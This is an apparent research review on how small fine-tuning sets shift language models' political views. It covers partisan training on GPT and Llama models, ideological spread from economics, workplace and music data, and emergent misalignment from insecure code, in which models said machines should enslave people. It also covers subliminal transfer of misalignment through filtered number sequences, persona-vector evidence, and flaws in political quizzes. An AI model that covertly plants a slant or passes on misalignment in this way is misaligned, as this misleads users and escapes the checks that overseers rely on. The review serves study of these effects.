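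On immigration, however, left-leaning examples had a much larger effect than right-leaning ones. A hundred left-leaning examples moved the score from about zero to roughly −0.7, while a hundred right-leaning examples barely changed it. Even 1,000 right-leaning examples moved it only to +0.22.

Chen and colleagues describe the original model as relatively neutral on immigration, but its lean score was almost zero because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out. Half its answers leaned left, 48% leaned right and only 2% were neutral. After the model was trained on 1,000 right-leaning answers about gender, 25% of its immigration answers leaned left, 47% leaned right and 28% were neutral. The share of right-leaning answers had hardly changed, so the score moved right only because neutral answers replaced left-leaning ones, which the score alone doesn't show.

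The mildness of the right-leaning training answers may also have contributed. By GPT-4's labels, about 43% of them clearly leaned right, while about 98% of the left-leaning answers clearly leaned left. An American annotator who read a sample from all six subjects found far fewer neutral answers than GPT-4 did, so the real imbalance may be smaller, but the two sets were probably not equally strong. The experiment therefore cannot show whether right-leaning views on immigration are harder to teach.

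Developers rarely fine-tune a model on political answers alone, so the team mixed its 1,000 examples about gender into Alpaca, the set of about 52,000 machine-written tasks and answers that Bhatia and colleagues also used. There was only about one slanted example for every fifty ordinary ones, but Llama-2-7B still shifted substantially in the intended direction. Because the experiment still used 1,000 slanted examples, it does not show that 20 in a set of 1,000 would have the same effect, although the ratio is the same.

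Chen and colleagues chose Alpaca as neutral material, but fine-tuning on it alone moved Llama-2-7B leftward. They suggest that the set contains some ideological content. Bhatia and colleagues' results for Alpaca and immigration are consistent with this. Alpaca's answers may reflect the leanings of the model that wrote them. A developer who adds ordinary examples to dilute a slant may therefore be adding another slant, and should measure the effect of fine-tuning on those examples alone before treating them as neutral.

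### Preference pairs and real politicians

The examples in Chen and colleagues' study are answers for the model to imitate. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) also tried preference tuning, on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from political forums on Reddit. They then used a larger model, Llama3-70B, to discard posts that did not express the intended ideology and to write an instruction that each remaining post could answer. This gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples.

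Social media posts make poor model answers, so the researchers also had Llama3-70B write a polished answer from the intended side and another from the opposite side. For a question about how to check that a source is credible, for example, the preferred answer in the right-leaning set relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, while the rejected answer relies on the *New York Times* and the BBC. The researchers trained on 2,800 such pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left, using DPO and low-rank adaptation on a single graphics processor.

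Agiza and colleagues report that both kinds of training moved the models towards the intended side. They measured this on the Political Compass and by having GPT-4 score answers to five questions from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). One question appears twice, so only four are different, and two of those are about Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Four questions are too few to show how broadly the models' views changed. The team also didn't try smaller sets, so the method may need far fewer than 2,300 pairs. The result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that DPO can change a model's views when the paired answers differ in values.

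The format of the examples also mattered. When Agiza and colleagues trained models on the posts without instructions, the models moved towards the intended ideology less efficiently. Feng and colleagues also found mostly modest shifts after further pretraining on partisan news and Reddit text. A few thousand direct answers to questions seem to influence a model's answers more than the same opinions in raw text, though no experiment here compares the two on equal amounts of data.

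Chen and colleagues' training answers and the preference pairs in PoliTune reflect a language model's idea of what the American left and right think. Paschalides and colleagues instead used politicians' own views, collecting 250,760 statements by 447 US politicians from the website OnTheIssues. They distinguished five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. For example, a progressive-left position might be to ban fossil fuels immediately, and a left-wing one to replace them over a decade.

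The team placed politicians on the scale using records of which members of Congress had co-sponsored each other's bills. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks a table of co-sponsorship counts into separate patterns. The strongest pattern mostly reflects how active members are, and the second usually separates left from right, so a member's value on it serves as an ideology score. Members who sponsor the same bills get similar scores whatever their party.

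Paschalides and colleagues fine-tuned three models, Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3, first towards the left or right in general and then towards one of the five positions. The training tasks included answering questions, completing passages from party manifestos and ranking statements. They report that fine-tuning made the models much better at representing these finer distinctions, so partisan fine-tuning can do more than shift a model left or right.

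A shift in lean can also hide a change in whether the model answers. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of a small Llama model (about one billion parameters) to calibrate a scale. The scale first estimates how likely a model is to avoid a question, then which way its answers lean. The ordinary versions often avoided the question. If partisan training makes such a model start answering, its lean score will change even if the few answers it gave before already leaned the same way. Chen and colleagues' test prompt, which asked for a distinct leaning, would mostly conceal the change in how often the model answers.

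### Fine-tuning compared with a prompt

People can also get partisan answers from a model without any training examples, by asking for them. Researchers often give the model a persona (a character to play) with an instruction such as "You are an assistant who supports the Republican party".

Such instructions often produce the requested slant, though less reliably on some subjects. Chen and colleagues obtained their partisan answers by asking GPT-4 for a left-leaning or right-leaning response. When GPT-4 later classified these answers, it labeled at least 97% of the left-leaning ones correctly on every subject except science, where the figure was 71%. For the right-leaning answers, the figure was about 88% on guns, the economy and immigration, but far lower on the other three subjects. Agiza and colleagues also used a prompt, telling Llama3-70B to write the answers for their preference pairs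 as a supporter of one of the parties. Fine-tuning on these answers took the slant that a prompt had produced in one model and copied it into the weights of another. Llama-2-7B closely matched its training mixture, which suggests that fine-tuning can copy a slant fairly exactly.

A prompt can therefore change a single answer at least as much as fine-tuning can. But a persona disappears when someone deletes the instruction, and anyone who can read the prompt can see it. A slant from fine-tuning stays in the model and isn't visible in the prompt. It can also spread to subjects that whoever chose the examples never considered, whereas someone who writes "supports the Republican party" knows that the instruction covers both guns and taxes.

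Paschalides and colleagues found that explicit ideological prompts added only minor refinements to the effects of fine-tuning. This does not show that prompts are weak in general, because the study started from base models, and a prompt to adopt a position changes less when the model already expresses it. An assistant trained to follow instructions may respond much more strongly to such prompts, as GPT-4 did when it wrote the training answers.

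Solaiman and Dennison asked whether putting their 80 questions and answers in the prompt would have the same effect as fine-tuning, but they could not test this because the prompt would have been too long for GPT-3. Current models accept prompts of that length, so the comparison would now be easy to run. If the effects were equal, that would support the idea that a small fine-tuning set mainly selects among views the model can already express.

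### The experiments side by side

The models that these teams fine-tuned on partisan answers all came out in 2024 or earlier, as did GPT-3, which PALMS used. The open models among them have at most 13 billion parameters. Bhatia and colleagues also tested Qwen 3, a model family from 2025. None of these studies included the largest commercial models of 2025 and 2026. The PALMS results suggest that larger models might need even fewer examples, but newer models go through much more post-training, which could make their answers harder to change. It is unclear from these experiments which effect is stronger.

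The table below includes two experiments from the previous section for comparison. Its last column uses several scales, so shifts can be compared only between rows that use the same measure.

| Study | Model | Examples | Method | Measure | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 80 questions and answers | Fine-tuning | Fit with written positions, rated 1 to 5 | From 2.9 to 3.9; political direction not measured |
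| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 100 answers about gender | Fine-tuning | Lean score on three other subjects | Clear in both directions on the economy and race; only leftward on immigration |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 1,000 answers on one subject | Fine-tuning | Average lean score on the other five subjects | 0.54 rightward or 0.42 leftward |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | About 1,000 answers on one subject | Fine-tuning | Average lean score on the other five subjects | About 1.2 rightward or 0.32 leftward |
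| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 answers about gender among about 52,000 ordinary examples | Fine-tuning | Lean score on three other subjects | Substantial, towards the intended side |
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B | 2,800 pairs (right) or 2,300 pairs (left) | DPO with low-rank adaptation | GPT-4 score from 0 to 20, and the Political Compass | Towards the intended side |
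| Waight and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 6,400 government-scripted news articles | Continued pretraining | Share of Chinese answers more favourable to China's government than the original model's | Almost 80% |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Smallest Llama 3 model tested | 9,453 pairs | DPO | Probability of supporting immigration | Up by 0.53 |

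## Why can narrow, ordinary-looking data shift views on unrelated subjects?

The partisan sets in the experiments above consisted mostly of answers that took a side on political questions. Companies more often fine-tune a model on material from their own business, such as advice on pricing or staff policy, and have no obvious reason to expect this to change what it writes about prisons. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that it can. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on sets of 50 to 200 examples and then asked it about other subjects. They call a shift in a model's views on subjects absent from its fine-tuning data "ideological generalisation".

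### Lessons in economics, opinions on crime

The main sets share 200 questions about economics, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. One question is what a government should tax. The right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption and keeping rates low, because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth, because the rich hold most of both. An economist could defend either answer, and both would pass an automatic check for harmful content. The team confirmed by keyword search and by hand that the answers covered only economics.

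The team measured the effect's breadth, or how far it reaches beyond the training subject, by asking the original and fine-tuned models the same questions. A model judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a subject is the mean score after fine-tuning minus the mean score before, and the effect is broad if many subjects show a shift that differs reliably from zero. This scale is half as long as the one used earlier for the lean score, so a shift of 0.2 here covers the same fraction of the scale as a shift of 0.4 there.

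On average, the right-leaning economics set shifted answers on other subjects rightward by 0.19, and the left-leaning set shifted them leftward by 0.17. Each set reliably shifted answers on all ten main subjects, including criminal justice, health, education and events before 1900. Answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food also moved, though less. Answers to control questions about hobbies and practical skills barely moved, so fine-tuning had not pushed every score in one direction.

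Graham and colleagues also ran a test that needs no judge, in which the model chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. Over 159 questions, the model trained on left-leaning economics picked the left-leaning option 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained on balanced economics and 23% for the one trained on right-leaning economics. The effects were smaller on Gemma-3, an open model from Google, and on survey questions.

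The balanced economics set also moved GPT-4.1 rightward, by about 0.05 on average across the ten subjects and by 0.11 on criminal justice. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications. A more important reason may be that the original model leaned slightly left, so any move towards the middle counts as rightward. On economics questions held back from training, the original model scored 0.54 and the balanced one 0.50, the midpoint. Either way, a company that trains a model on carefully balanced answers may change the model's lean on subjects the company never considered.

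Tone also affected the size of the shift. When the team rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's conversational style but kept their content, the average rightward shift fell from about 0.20 to 0.13 and the leftward shift from 0.19 to 0.16. (These averages come from the paper's detailed tables, which differ slightly from its headline figures.) The balanced set's shift almost disappeared.

### Business advice, staff policy and country music

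Graham and colleagues designed the economics sets to lean one way. They also wrote sets that resemble what a company might use. One pair contains 62 answers on practical finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, and produced shifts of 0.14 rightward and 0.13 leftward, about three-quarters of the main effect.

Another set contains only 50 answers on workplace policy, written as a human-resources consultant. When a manager asks why women leave the company at higher rates, for example, the answer attributes this to a systemic problem and suggests a pay audit. This set shifted the model leftward by 0.15, about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics set did. Many American readers would recognise the answers as progressive, but a company could adopt them for legal or commercial reasons without meaning to change the model's politics. The team did not write a neutral or right-leaning version,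 so some of the shift might come from the subject or the consultant's tone.

The music sets contain no policy. In one, the model's answers favor country songs with "real instruments" and clean lyrics, and in its counterpart they favor pop, indie and hip-hop. In the published figures, answers on the same ten subjects shifted by an average of about 0.22 rightward with the country set and 0.15 leftward with its counterpart. Another set, in which the model's answers praise classical music and disparage popular taste, had mixed effects, moving answers about personal relationships rightward by 0.19 but answers about the environment leftward by 0.08. Graham and colleagues explain that a snobbish music professor has no clear place on the political scale.

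A standard test of the model's abilities would not have revealed any of this. On a test of arithmetic word problems, the original model scored 94.6%, and every fine-tuned model but one scored within a point of that. The exception, which had learned false claims about food safety, lost 16 points.

Graham and colleagues tested whether ordinary examples would dilute the effect by adding 200 answers on programming and practical tasks to the 200 on economics. The left-leaning set kept about half its effect and still shifted views on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning set kept only about a tenth and reliably shifted views on two. The researchers suggest that dilution weakens a slant more when the slant opposes the model's original lean. The ordinary answers might also have had a lean, as Alpaca seems to have had, but the team did not test them alone.

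### Comparison with the same examples in a prompt

Amplification is the shift from fine-tuning minus the shift from few-shot prompting with examples from the same set. To get the prompted shift, the team put five training questions and answers in the original model's prompt, told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and measured the shift as before. On criminal justice, for example, fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved the model rightward by 0.31, while the prompt moved it leftward by 0.11, so amplification was 0.42 rightward.

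| Subject | Right-leaning examples, in a prompt | Right-leaning examples, fine-tuned | Left-leaning examples, in a prompt | Left-leaning examples, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.11 leftward | 0.31 rightward | 0.19 leftward | 0.18 leftward |
| Environment | 0.11 rightward | 0.22 rightward | 0.15 leftward | 0.19 leftward |
| Health | 0.02 leftward | 0.18 rightward | 0.19 leftward | 0.24 leftward |
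| Education | 0.04 rightward | 0.25 rightward | 0.17 leftward | 0.21 leftward |
| Personal relationships | 0.04 rightward | 0.15 rightward | 0.13 leftward | 0.14 leftward |
| Cultural taste | 0.04 rightward | 0.11 rightward | 0.15 leftward | 0.21 leftward |
| Average of all ten subjects | 0.01 rightward | 0.20 rightward | 0.15 leftward | 0.20 leftward |

Graham and colleagues conclude that a prompt shows which way fine-tuning will push a model, and that fine-tuning pushes it further. The table only partly supports this. For left-leaning economics, five examples in a prompt produced about three-quarters of the shift, and average amplification was 0.04. For right-leaning economics, average amplification was 0.19, because the prompt had almost no overall effect outside economics and moved criminal justice the wrong way. On economics, the prompt produced most of the shift for both sides. A company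 that used a prompt to preview fine-tuning would have expected the right-leaning set to affect economics and little else.

The comparison also uses five examples in the prompt but 200 in fine-tuning, where the model saw each one four times, so some of the amplification may come from the number of examples rather than from fine-tuning itself. Testing a prompt with all 200 would separate the two explanations and answer the question that Solaiman and Dennison could not test on GPT-3.

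### Answers far outside the training data

Some of the fine-tuned models expressed extreme views in response to open questions. Graham and colleagues asked eight questions of the form "What do you think about [X]?", mostly about ethnic and social groups, and collected 20 answers to each. A model judge classed 28% of the answers as extreme after training on right-leaning economics, 51% after training on the country-music set, and 0% for the original model and the balanced economics models. In examples from the paper, the model trained on right-leaning economics attributed racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination, and described differences in behaviour between ethnic groups as substantially heritable.

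The conversational version of the right-leaning economics set produced only 2% extreme answers, and the right-leaning finance set produced 8%. The left-leaning economics set produced 1% and the workplace set produced none, but questions about ethnic groups reveal racial prejudice better than left-wing extremism. When asked to make the strongest case for violent revolution, the model trained on left-leaning economics argued that real redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. Complying with such a request doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more extreme, so the open questions are better evidence.

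The food-safety sets show that tone can spread to other subjects even when the training answers are accurate. One set gives accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. A model trained on it became much more credulous about health in general, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also pushed back less on 40 prompts in which users describe delusions or dangerous plans, such as stopping chemotherapy, scoring 0.58 against the original model's 0.74. But scores on the control questions about hobbies also shifted, by 0.27, so the judge was probably scoring the wellness tone as well as the beliefs. This is less of a problem for the pushback scores, because they measure whether the model corrected the user.

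### An inferred persona, or eroded safety training?

Such effects have two main explanations. The first, the persona account, is that fine-tuning teaches the model to write as the kind of person who would have given the training answers. The base model has learned from pretraining which opinions and tastes tend to occur together. When the fine-tuning examples fit one kind of writer better than another, training on them makes that writer's other opinions more likely too.

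Weak clues could add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a conservative and a progressive writer are equally likely at first, and the conservative is 10% more likely than the progressive to produce each training answer. If the answers are independent evidence, five of them raise the odds that the writer is conservative to 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 to 1, and 50 raise them to about 117 to 1. No single answer would strike a reader as partisan. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and real answers repeat one another's clues, but the example shows why a set can lean more strongly than any answer in it.

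On the erosion account, fine-tuning overwrites part of the post-training that had made the model cautious, rather than adding a new character, and the model falls back on habits from pretraining. Computer scientists call such losses catastrophic forgetting. If erosion were the whole explanation, the direction in which a model's views shift should depend little on what the new examples recommend.

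The economics experiment is strong evidence against that. The left-leaning and right-leaning sets share the same questions, number of examples and academic style, yet they moved the model in opposite directions on subjects neither set mentions. The extreme answers also differed in ways that fit different characters. The model trained on right-leaning economics agreed with racial theories phrased in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories, while the one trained on food pseudoscience accepted almost any claim framed as a challenge to the mainstream, from the left or the right.

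Erosion probably still contributes to the extreme answers. Graham and colleagues gave the models 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views, many of them leading, and scored the answers for extremity. In the run with the most answers per prompt, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced economics model 0.29 and the right-leaning one 0.40. Balanced lessons on taxation don't suggest an extremist speaker, so more than half of the right-leaning model's increase may come from weaker resistance to leading questions. On the open questions, the balanced model gave no extreme answers. Fine-tuning of any kind may therefore make a model easier to lead into extreme answers, while the slant of the examples affects the views it expresses without being led.

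One result fits neither account well. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, the original model chose right 44.5% of the time. After training on right-leaning economics it chose right 49% of the time, and after training on left-leaning economics, 36%. Conservatives are not known to prefer right turns, so the model seems to have linked the political and directional meanings of "right". Some of the generalisation may therefore come from word association.

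### Evidence from insecure code

The best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples starts to behave harmfully in many other contexts. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that machines should enslave people, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1.

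The control sets help to separate the possible causes. Training on secure code did not have the effect, so code alone was not responsible. Training on the same insecure code also did not have the effect when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The answers were identical, but the request removed the apparent intent to deceive a customer by leaving a security hole unmentioned. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalises from the intent it infers, as the persona account would predict.

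Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so more often but did not become broadly harmful, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. Becoming less likely to refuse is therefore a different change from becoming broadly harmful.

A further test used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model with no post-training to erode. It too gave harmful answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. Because the base model answered everything with code, the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, where insecure code is hard to tell apart from a malicious answer. They advise caution about the exact rates, but the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code results makes it unlikely that erosion of safety training is the only cause.

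*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning merely returns a model to its state before post-training. If it did, the harmful fine-tuned model should resemble the base model question by question. The study compared how harmless the two models' answers were on 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 ordinary user questions. The average correlation was about 0.30 on both sets, so the base model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation between questions in the fine-tuned model's scores. The base model follows instructions poorly, which could hide some of the resemblance.

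Their study also has evidence for erosion. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Both sets made the models broadly less aligned, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. A malicious persona can hardly explain why the upvoted answers had any such effect.

### When the clues are too weak

Insecure code is flawed, but *Weird Generalization* (2025), by Betley and other colleagues, used harmless data. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), the earlier paper found that a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. An outdated bird name suggests when the writer lived, but it gives a model no reason to become less cautious.

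Terry tried something similar with politics. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples of questions and answers about the model's favourite sports team. The answers in one set are teams from the American South, and those in the other are from coastal states. He expected the first model to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Before the test, he chose nine questions for the model to answer with a number from 0 to 9. Eight ask how much it supports something, such as immigration or abortion, and the ninth asks how big a problem climate change is.

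Both models changed a lot, but in similar ways. Each supported both gun rights, a conservative position, and abortion, a liberal one, more than the original did. The original usually put over 95% of its probability on a single number, whereas the fine-tuned models spread theirs out. They often could not defend their ratings when asked, and one explanation began with "Shafts of anxiety", so some of the change was probably noise. The training may also have taught the models to state opinions at all, since the original usually replied that it had none. A third set with teams from everywhere would have helped to separate these effects, but Terry did not include one.

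The persona account has to explain why country music moved GPT-4.1 rightward when Southern teams did not have that effect on Qwen. Perhaps a team's name is a weak clue to its supporters' politics, because they vote both ways, while the country-music answers also express attitudes, for example about decency in lyrics. But the two experiments also used different models and training settings, and either could be the reason. Until someone can predict which clues a model will pick up, the persona account is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

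### Looking for the persona inside the model

If a persona causes the shift, it should correspond to something in the model's internal numbers (its activations) that researchers can find and change. Betley and colleagues describe work on "persona vectors", which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. Adding or subtracting such a vector raises or lowers emergent misalignment, which is evidence of a cause and not only of a correlation. They also cite a study in which training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a feature that the researchers labelled a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

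In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied political views in individual neurons, the units that produce the activations. For each of six subjects, they used Chen and colleagues' openly partisan answers to train left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models, and recorded which neurons differed most between the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed on all six subjects, which the researchers call general political neurons. Under 1% were specific to particular subjects.

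They then copied the activations of the general neurons from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it was answering. This moved its answers rightward on all subjects, whereas copying the activations of subject-specific neurons mainly affected that subject. When the team froze the general neurons during fine-tuning, the spread to other subjects fell by an average of 20%. These results suggest a shared political component, but other parts of the model must also contribute, since most of the spread remained. Nobody has yet shown that training on finance or music affects the same neurons.

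It is still puzzling that a model learns a general trait when a narrow habit would fit its examples equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* cites Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. In other words, a model needs a smaller change to give bad advice on every subject than to give it only about, say, medicine, because the narrow habit also requires it to learn when not to give bad advice.

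*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason to treat the internal evidence as unsettled. It reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. Much of this apparent cure depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers equalised the lengths and kept the meaning, they could make the same model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They found little evidence of a stable internal signature. The effects of superficial features in a training set can therefore be mistaken for changes in a model's character. Differences in style or length are less likely to explain the opposite shifts in the economics experiment, where the two sides' answers share a format, than to explain the differences between the music and economics sets.

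### Traits that no reader can find in the data

In all these experiments, a careful reader could see the clue, whether it was a low-tax argument or a security hole. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a trait can also pass through data in which people and language models find no trace of it. They call this subliminal learning, and it happens in distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model.

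In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and kept 10,000. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these outputs. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy more than 60%. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that had not been given a favourite animal did not produce such a shift.

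Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter removed the 56% of solutions that had wrong answers or that a model judge flagged for any sign of misalignment. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

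The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights, or from models that already behave very similarly. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B, or the reverse. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and an OpenAI developer says they share the same starting weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a coded reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick it up.

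A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance d from those weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some set of prompts change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A student that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The inner product of that step with d is a positive multiple of |Jd|², so the student moves towards the teacher unless Jd is zero. The prompts can be about anything. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof explains why the effect is possible but not how large it will be.

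Someone who checks the training data by reading it can see that the workplace answers favour one view of management, but would not guess from them how the model will answer questions about criminal justice. The number sequences contain nothing a reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most frequent outputs by hand, used a model judge, and put the data in a prompt to see whether the model would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably found it, so the few-shot preview that Graham and colleagues suggest would fail here.

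A record of which model wrote the data can help. The Olmo team took many of its example answers from GPT-4.1, which has a different base model from Olmo 3, so the answers should not pass on a hidden trait, although they could still pass on a visible slant. The risk is greater when a company trains a new model on text from an earlier version with the same starting weights, as companies commonly do. Broad effects don't require hidden signals, since the chemistry answers that made models less aligned came from people. Cloud and colleagues tested whether favourite animals, favourite trees and misalignment can pass through numbers, but none of these studies tested whether a political lean can.

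## How far can the fine-tuning results be trusted?

In most experiments on small fine-tuning sets, researchers give a model a political test, fine-tune it, and repeat the test. If the score moves towards the side the examples favour, they conclude that the examples changed the model's lean. But the score can also move because the model now handles multiple-choice questions differently, or because a language model grading the answers scores their new tone differently. A test taken straight after training also cannot show whether the change will last.

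### A quiz made for people

Several of the research teams, including Feng's and Agiza's, used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz written for human voters. Of its 62 statements, 14 are about the economy, 18 are about personal values, and the rest cover subjects such as religion and sex. One of the economic statements is "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into a position on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian), using a formula that its makers have not published.

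In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models. Ten had used prompts designed to make the model choose one of the four answers. The researchers then gave the quiz to ten models from 2023 without such a prompt. Even the model that chose an answer most often, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose one for about a quarter of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never did. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't choose an answer, and found that the models had argued both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only 6.

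Pressing the models to answer had mixed effects. Telling them that the user would lose their job without an answer made one version of GPT-3.5 answer more often, made the Llama 2 models stop choosing, and had almost no effect on GPT-4. A forced score therefore often reflects which side a model picks when it would normally pick neither.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's chart for 2020. Still, both models in this test, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

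The answer format also mattered. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in multiple-choice form, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format makes models more likely to agree. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic scale were shifts to the right.

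One rewording moved GPT-3.5's economic score by 1.7 points, while training on partisan text moved RoBERTa's by an average of 0.6 to 0.9. Using the same wording before and after training removes much of this noise, as long as fine-tuning does not change how the model reacts to that wording. Feng's team took more care than most by letting models answer freely and testing several paraphrases.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the quiz because Rozado found in 2024 that models lean the same way on many different political tests. That finding supports using the quiz to identify the general direction of a model's bias, but it is a weaker reason to trust a shift of a point or two.

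### Film reviews and mathematics move the score too

A more serious problem for fine-tuning studies is that the score moves even when the training data has nothing to do with politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on four kinds of task, using one political and one non-political dataset for each:

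| Task | Non-political data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political lean |
| Conversation | General assistant chats | Conversations between US voters and chatbots |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

The researchers gave each original and fine-tuned model the quiz in ten wordings and under eight combinations of settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and obtained 2,693 complete results. Four models, four tasks and two scales made 32 comparisons for each type of data. Going by the published percentages, the non-political data moved the score significantly in 26 of them and the political data in 24. The researchers found a similar pattern on another online quiz, 8 Values.

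Some non-political datasets shifted the models' economic scores more than political ones did. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's score by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 for political news. Training on mathematics moved Llama 3's score by 3.2 points, compared with only 0.4 for the political question-and-answer sessions.

Kamal and colleagues argue that reading mathematical formulae doesn't change anyone's politics, so a test whose score changes after a model is trained on formulae may not be measuring the model's politics. It may also be that unrelated training actually alters what a model writes about politics, as training on insecure code alters what it writes about human beings. Either way, a shift after political training does not by itself show that the political content caused it.

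Kamal and colleagues also conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference, which goes beyond their evidence. They counted how often each type of data produced a significant shift, but the size and direction of the shifts often differed. Film reviews moved Gemma's social score by 0.4 points in one direction, and the labelled news articles moved it by 2.0 points in the other. On the social scale, the two versions of a model trained for the same task differed significantly at the 1% level in at least 12 of the 16 pairs.

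The count also depends on the significance threshold. For Gemma's social score, three of the four non-political sets have significant results at the usual 5% level but only one does at the 1% level, while three of the political sets do at both. Significance is probably overstated throughout, because most of the settings hardly affected the scores, so many of the 80 results for each model were close to repeats. The experiment compares political text with other text, and the political datasets were not designed to favour one side, so it does not test whether left-leaning and right-leaning examples have opposite effects.

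### Designs that isolate the slant

Opposed training sets can separate the effect of a slant from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Suppose that any fine-tuning moves a model's score by c, and that a slant adds d for left-leaning examples and subtracts d for right-leaning ones. The two versions then move by c + d and c − d, so the average of the shifts is c and half their difference is d. In the economics experiment by Graham and colleagues, GPT-4.1 moved leftward by 0.17 and rightward by 0.19, so d is 0.18 and c is only 0.01, to the right. The right-leaning version alone would not have been enough to separate the two effects. The calculation assumes that both sets are equally strong, which Chen's sets about gender probably were not.

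Terry's experiment with sports teams shows how misleading a single fine-tuning set can be. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while the model trained on Southern teams and the one trained on coastal teams both sometimes gave a 1. Both also often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave 5. Anyone who had trained only the Southern model could have concluded that Southern teams make a model socially conservative.

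By this standard, the evidence from openly partisan answers is well supported, because Chen, Agiza and their colleagues all trained opposed versions. The workplace-policy result is less certain because that set had no opposed version.

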